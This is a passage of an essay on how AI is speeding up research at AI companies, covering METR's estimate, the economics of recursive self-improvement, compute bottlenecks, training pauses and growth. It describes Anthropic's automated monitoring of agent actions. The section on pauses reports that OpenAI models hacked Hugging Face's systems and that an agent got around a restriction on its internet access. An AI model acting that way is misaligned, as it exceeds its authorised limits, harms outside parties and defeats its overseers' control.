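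Anthropic also delegates some of the checking to AI. About 30,000 agents work on its main internal platform at any time. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one action in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people receive about 50 of the most urgent.

### Faster, but not yet self-sustaining

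The best outside evidence is a study by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* ("Anthropic nearly doubles the pace at which it develops its models") summarises it. Between August and October 2026, METR interviewed Anthropic staff and saw information on the company's training, its computing power and the results of its unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

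METR attributed about 80% of this speed-up to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant. By that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic similarly thought AI was speeding up its research significantly but not yet doubling its pace. Employees were far more optimistic, with some guessing in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

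METR's estimate could be too high, because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, citing confidentiality, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

AI progress can speed up without becoming self-sustaining. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They estimate that algorithms have to become about 15% more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. The feedback loop sustains itself only if the better model speeds up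 research enough to find the next 15%. They assume that algorithms improve in proportion to research effort, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

They estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain from AI. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

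At that strength, each improvement leads to another about 60% as large. These extra gains would shrink toward zero, so an outside boost, such as a new supply of chips, would eventually produce about two and a half times its direct effect.

The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that the engineers overestimated their gains, and AI research needs computers as well as people. One estimate puts staff at a third of the cost of training a model. If they make up the same share of research costs, a fourfold gain in their productivity would raise research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point rather than 9%.

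The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A newer estimate of ten times would lower the threshold to 7%, in which case the loop might already be sustaining itself. But research inputs have probably been growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

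Two of the authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The gain per point is also probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### Easy gains and scarce computing power

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think that agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If so, research could speed up for a year or two and then slow down when only the hard problems are left.

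Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to nothing, training would still use half as much computing power as before, and progress would then stall until someone improved the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are cheap to check, such as making a program run faster, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test.

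AI also seems to be getting better at judgement. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers. Its April 2026 model made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

Inference Magazine's early 2025 article *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies run short of computing power to test ideas before they run short of researchers. It quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that ten times as much computing power would make the programme about five times as fast. Automated researchers use the same chips as the experiments, so the article concludes that a company should run none unless their ideas are better than those of its best people.

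That conclusion now looks too strong. OpenAI has chosen to give its coding agents far more of its research computing, so it presumably values their work more than the experiments it gave up. But experiments still matter a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training of its models only 10%.

It is unclear how far extra research labour can make up for a lack of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data from AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. New algorithms may also be of little use without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an advance in algorithms helps only up to the level that a company's computing power can support.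 In that case, automated researchers might discover methods that no one could use until more data centres opened.

### When willing companies stop

Companies eager to delegate work to AI sometimes take it back. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a start-up. Training that prepares models for release stopped for two weeks, according to OpenAI, and the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

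In September, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause, covering training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests.

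A two-week pause loses only about 4% of a year's progress. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast, a company could stop research for nearly five months every year and still make as much progress as one that worked all year without AI.

Longer pauses could matter much more, and better models won't necessarily prevent them. OpenAI couldn't contain some of its agents' abilities, and more capable agents could be harder to contain. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace in September but disagreed on how to achieve it, while President Trump rejected new rules. Competition could shorten the pauses, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals.

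### Whether research or everyday work would add more to growth

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett challenge the idea that AI will change the economy mainly by speeding up research. They associate that idea with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and note that research and development has contributed only about a fifth of past growth in labour productivity.

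If productivity grows by 2% a year and research supplies one-fifth of that, or 0.4 points, a tenfold increase in research's contribution would raise growth to 5.6%. That would be a large acceleration but far from explosive. The one-fifth figure may be too low, because an idea from one firm often raises productivity at others, and statistics on firms' own research don't always capture these gains. If research supplied half of productivity growth, the same tenfold increase would raise growth to 11%.

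Erdil and Barnett also doubt that research will be automated much earlier than other work. Besides reasoning, researchers interpret images and keep track of projects over long periods. An AI that could do all of that could also do most other jobs, which are worth far more in total.

This argument is stronger for a chemistry laboratory than for AI research, much of which is done on computers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which raise output elsewhere. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities than in broad ones in the near term. Software and mathematics could then advance very quickly while agents that do accounting tasks, such as chasing missing receipts, improved only slightly.

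Automating research doesn't remove the other weak links either. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines take over producing ideas as well as goods, yet growth in the slower of their two scenarios still rises very gradually. Inference Magazine forecasts that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. Most of that would come from people handing ordinary office tasks to agents.

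I think Erdil and Barnett are right about where most of the output would come from. But research inside AI companies could still determine when the rest of the economy gets agents good enough to delegate to. In that case, the faster the research loop runs, the sooner people's reluctance to delegate would become the main limit on growth.

### What the companies need from everyone else

Research outside AI companies still depends heavily on people. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* ("Anthropic reveals what scientists use Claude for") reports on 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026 and compares them with how researchers spend their time.

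| Research task | Share of researchers' time | Share of Claude research sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting data | 28.6% | 11.5% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% |
| Writing and communicating | 16% | 32% |
| Developing ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% |

If AI did all the analysis and writing instantly, researchers could do about 1.8 times as much. If it did everything except collect data, which often means laboratory work, fieldwork or interviews, they could do 3.5 times as much.

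Some of the remaining work needs the cooperation of people who have nothing to do with AI. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test in patients. If AI found it in a month, the drug would still take about eight years to arrive, instead of twelve. Patients have to volunteer for the trials, regulators have to accept the results, and doctors have to prescribe the drug. Similarly, a new battery design needs a factory, which someone has to pay for before it produces anything.

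AI research also needs buildings and electricity, so people who have never used an AI agent can slow it by opposing data centres near their homes. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Cancelled projects over the past three years were worth $85 billion.

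The companies also need a great deal of money. Potlogea and Ho report that the best level of AI investment for 2025 in the GATE model was $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. They suggest that one possible reason for the gap is that investors expect regulation to slow adoption or governments to tax the profits heavily.

AI companies pay for research largely with investors' money, and investors expect customers to delegate more work in the future. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even minor obstacles to deployment would slow the growth of revenue and therefore of computing power. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If customers became more hesitant and revenue only doubled each year, it would be 8 times as large after three years instead of 27 times. If research budgets followed revenue, the companies would then have less than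 a third as much to spend on research.
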